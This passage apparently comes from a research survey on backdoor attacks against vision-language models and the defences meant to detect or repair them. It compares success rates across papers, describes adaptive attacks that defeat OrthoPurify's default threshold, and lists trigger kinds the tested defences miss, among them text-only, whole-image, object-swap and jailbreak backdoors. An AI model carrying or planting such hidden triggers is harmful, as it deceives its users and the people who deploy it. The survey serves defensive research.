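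Attackers who know the defence can also undermine repairs. OrthoPurify was tested on BadNet models trained to keep their weight changes close to those of clean fine-tuning. With the default 50° threshold, the ASR stayed above 91% for every such model whose backdoor worked. Lowering the threshold to 20° brought the ASR to zero, with little loss of clean performance. A defender who sees only a suspect model cannot tell that the default has failed, so the lower threshold looks like the safer starting point.

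PSR did better with its standard settings. In its hardest test, the attacker simulated the entire repair during training, and the ASR after the repair was at most 2.9%. As with CleanSight, the people who designed each repair also designed the attacks on it.

### When different teams run the same test

Zhifang Zhang and Lei Feng worked on CleanSight, PSR and OrthoPurify, so the comparison of CleanSight with OrthoPurify is not fully independent. It still confirms that CleanSight's official code stops BadNet on newly trained models. In tests by other teams, defences have tended to do well against familiar attacks and worse against new ones. For example, TrustVLA's detector did worse against GoBA, and CleanSight's did worse on models that write out their reasoning.

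Results can differ widely between papers even when the attack has the same name. Both repair papers used ordinary fine-tuning on clean data as a baseline, on backdoored LLaVA models that write COCO captions. The table shows the ASR after this fine-tuning, in per cent.

| Attack | Yang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| Blended | 93.2 | 0 |
| ISSBA | 83.6 | 1.8 |
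| WaNet | 96.3 | 0 |
| TrojVLM | 96.1 | 93.5 |
| VLOOD | 28.3 | 98.7 |

Before fine-tuning on clean data, every one of these backdoors worked at least 81% of the time. For four of the six attacks, one team would conclude that the fine-tuning mostly fails and the other that it mostly works. The teams tested different versions of VLOOD, since Yang and colleagues insert the attacker's phrase into the answer and Liu and colleagues replace the answer with it. The other differences in results are harder to explain, but a backdoor's strength probably depends on training details that vary between implementations of the same attack. Neither paper's main tables show how much results vary between training runs.

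### What the defence tests cover

| Defence | Triggers | Attacker's output | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanSight | Patch, overlay, invisible noise, warping | One fixed phrase | 32 billion parameters |
| PurMM | Small patches, including a logo | One fixed refusal | 8 billion |
| Trap on Text | Patch, overlay, either combined with a word | Refusals | 8 billion |
| DiSP | Patches, overlay | Refusal, fixed marker, dogs described as boats | 8 billion |
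| PSR | Patch, overlay, invisible noise, warping | One fixed phrase | 8 billion |
| OrthoPurify | Patch, overlay, invisible noise, warping | Fixed phrase, or one of three set outputs | 13 billion |

*BackdoorVLM* covers a wider range of attacks. Of its twelve attacks, three use text triggers, five use image triggers and four combine the two, and it applies them to five attack goals. It does not test any defences, a limitation noted in the paper, so it shows only which attacks a defence should be tested against.

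None of the six defences in the table has been tested against a trigger that appears only in the text. Repairing the connector is unlikely to remove such a trigger, because the question's words do not pass through the connector. Trap on Text would probably miss it too, because scrambling the question removes the trigger.

Combined triggers can also be much stronger than the weak one in Trap on Text's tests. In one *BackdoorVLM* experiment, an attack called VL-Trojan made LLaVA refuse 98.8% of the time when both the text and image parts of the trigger were present, but only 9.3% with the text alone and never with the image alone. A defence that masks the image part should stop most of these attacks, though neither CleanSight nor PurMM tests this.

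### Ordinary objects and whole images as triggers

Robotics researchers have used physical objects as triggers, but the tests of CleanSight, PurMM and Trap on Text used only artificial patterns. The experiments in *BackdoorVLM* also leave out physical triggers, although the paper lists an attack on driving models that uses them.

A trigger that is an ordinary object would make the right answer harder to recover. If the trigger is a red balloon and the user asks what the child is holding, masking the balloon stops the backdoor but also hides the answer. It could also be hard to tell a trigger from an object that the model should attend to because the question is about it.

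ImgTrojan, another attack in the benchmark, uses an entire picture as the trigger. It made LLaVA refuse 99.9% of the time with about 1% of the data poisoned. PurMM relies on the trigger being small, so it is unlikely to stop this attack, but Trap on Text might still detect it.

### Answers that vary

Most defence tests count how often the model gives a fixed phrase or refusal, but some backdoors produce different replies for different inputs. In the benchmark's "perceptual hijack", the model answers as if it were looking at the Mona Lisa. With a faint overlay as the trigger, the attack worked on 93.8% of images in LLaVA. The reply still depends on the question, so scrambling the question might change the reply enough for the backdoor to evade Trap on Text.

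In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a backdoor that lets the attacker choose the model's output after training. On LLaVA-1.6, it had success rates of up to 92% for descriptions that were not in the poisoned data. Their main tests include simple image transformations as defences, but not CleanSight or Trap on Text.

A backdoor that swaps one object for another may also be harder for CleanSight to detect. To call a car a banana in an otherwise accurate sentence, the model has to use the rest of the scene as well as the trigger, as it does with TrojVLM. DiSP is the only defence in the table tested on such a swap.

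The tests also don't include jailbreaks. In *BackdoorVLM*, an overlay made LLaVA comply with harmful requests 95.4% of the time. The normal response to these requests is a refusal, so a defence that restores normal behaviour would have to make the model refuse again.

### Larger models and other parts of the model

Only CleanSight has results on a model as large as 32 billion parameters, but differences between model families may matter as much as size. With about 1% of the data poisoned, the same overlay made LLaVA refuse 97.3% of the time but Qwen2.5-VL only 64.3%. LLaVA-1.5, the usual test model, may therefore be easier than most to attack with an overlay.

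Most defence tests also put the backdoor in the connector or in LoRA modules. *BackdoorVLM* shows that an attacker can instead plant it in the vision encoder or the language model alone. With 5% of the data poisoned, a patch made LLaVA refuse 99.8% of the time when only the vision encoder was trained, and 99.6% when only the language model was trained. Swapping objects was harder, with success rates of 41.4% for the vision encoder and 64.0% for the language model.

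A poisoned vision encoder could make token masking less effective, because the encoder can spread information about a small patch across many visual tokens. CleanSight's threat model excludes this attack, and PSR's tests cover only the connector.

OrthoPurify has the widest coverage here because it can treat any weight matrix that fine-tuning changed. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) for BadNet and TrojVLM to zero, both when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the vision encoder and connector together and when they fine-tuned the whole 7-billion-parameter model. Against BadVision, which alters only the vision encoder, it reduced the ASR from 96.9% to 6.8%, compared with 2.7% on clean images.
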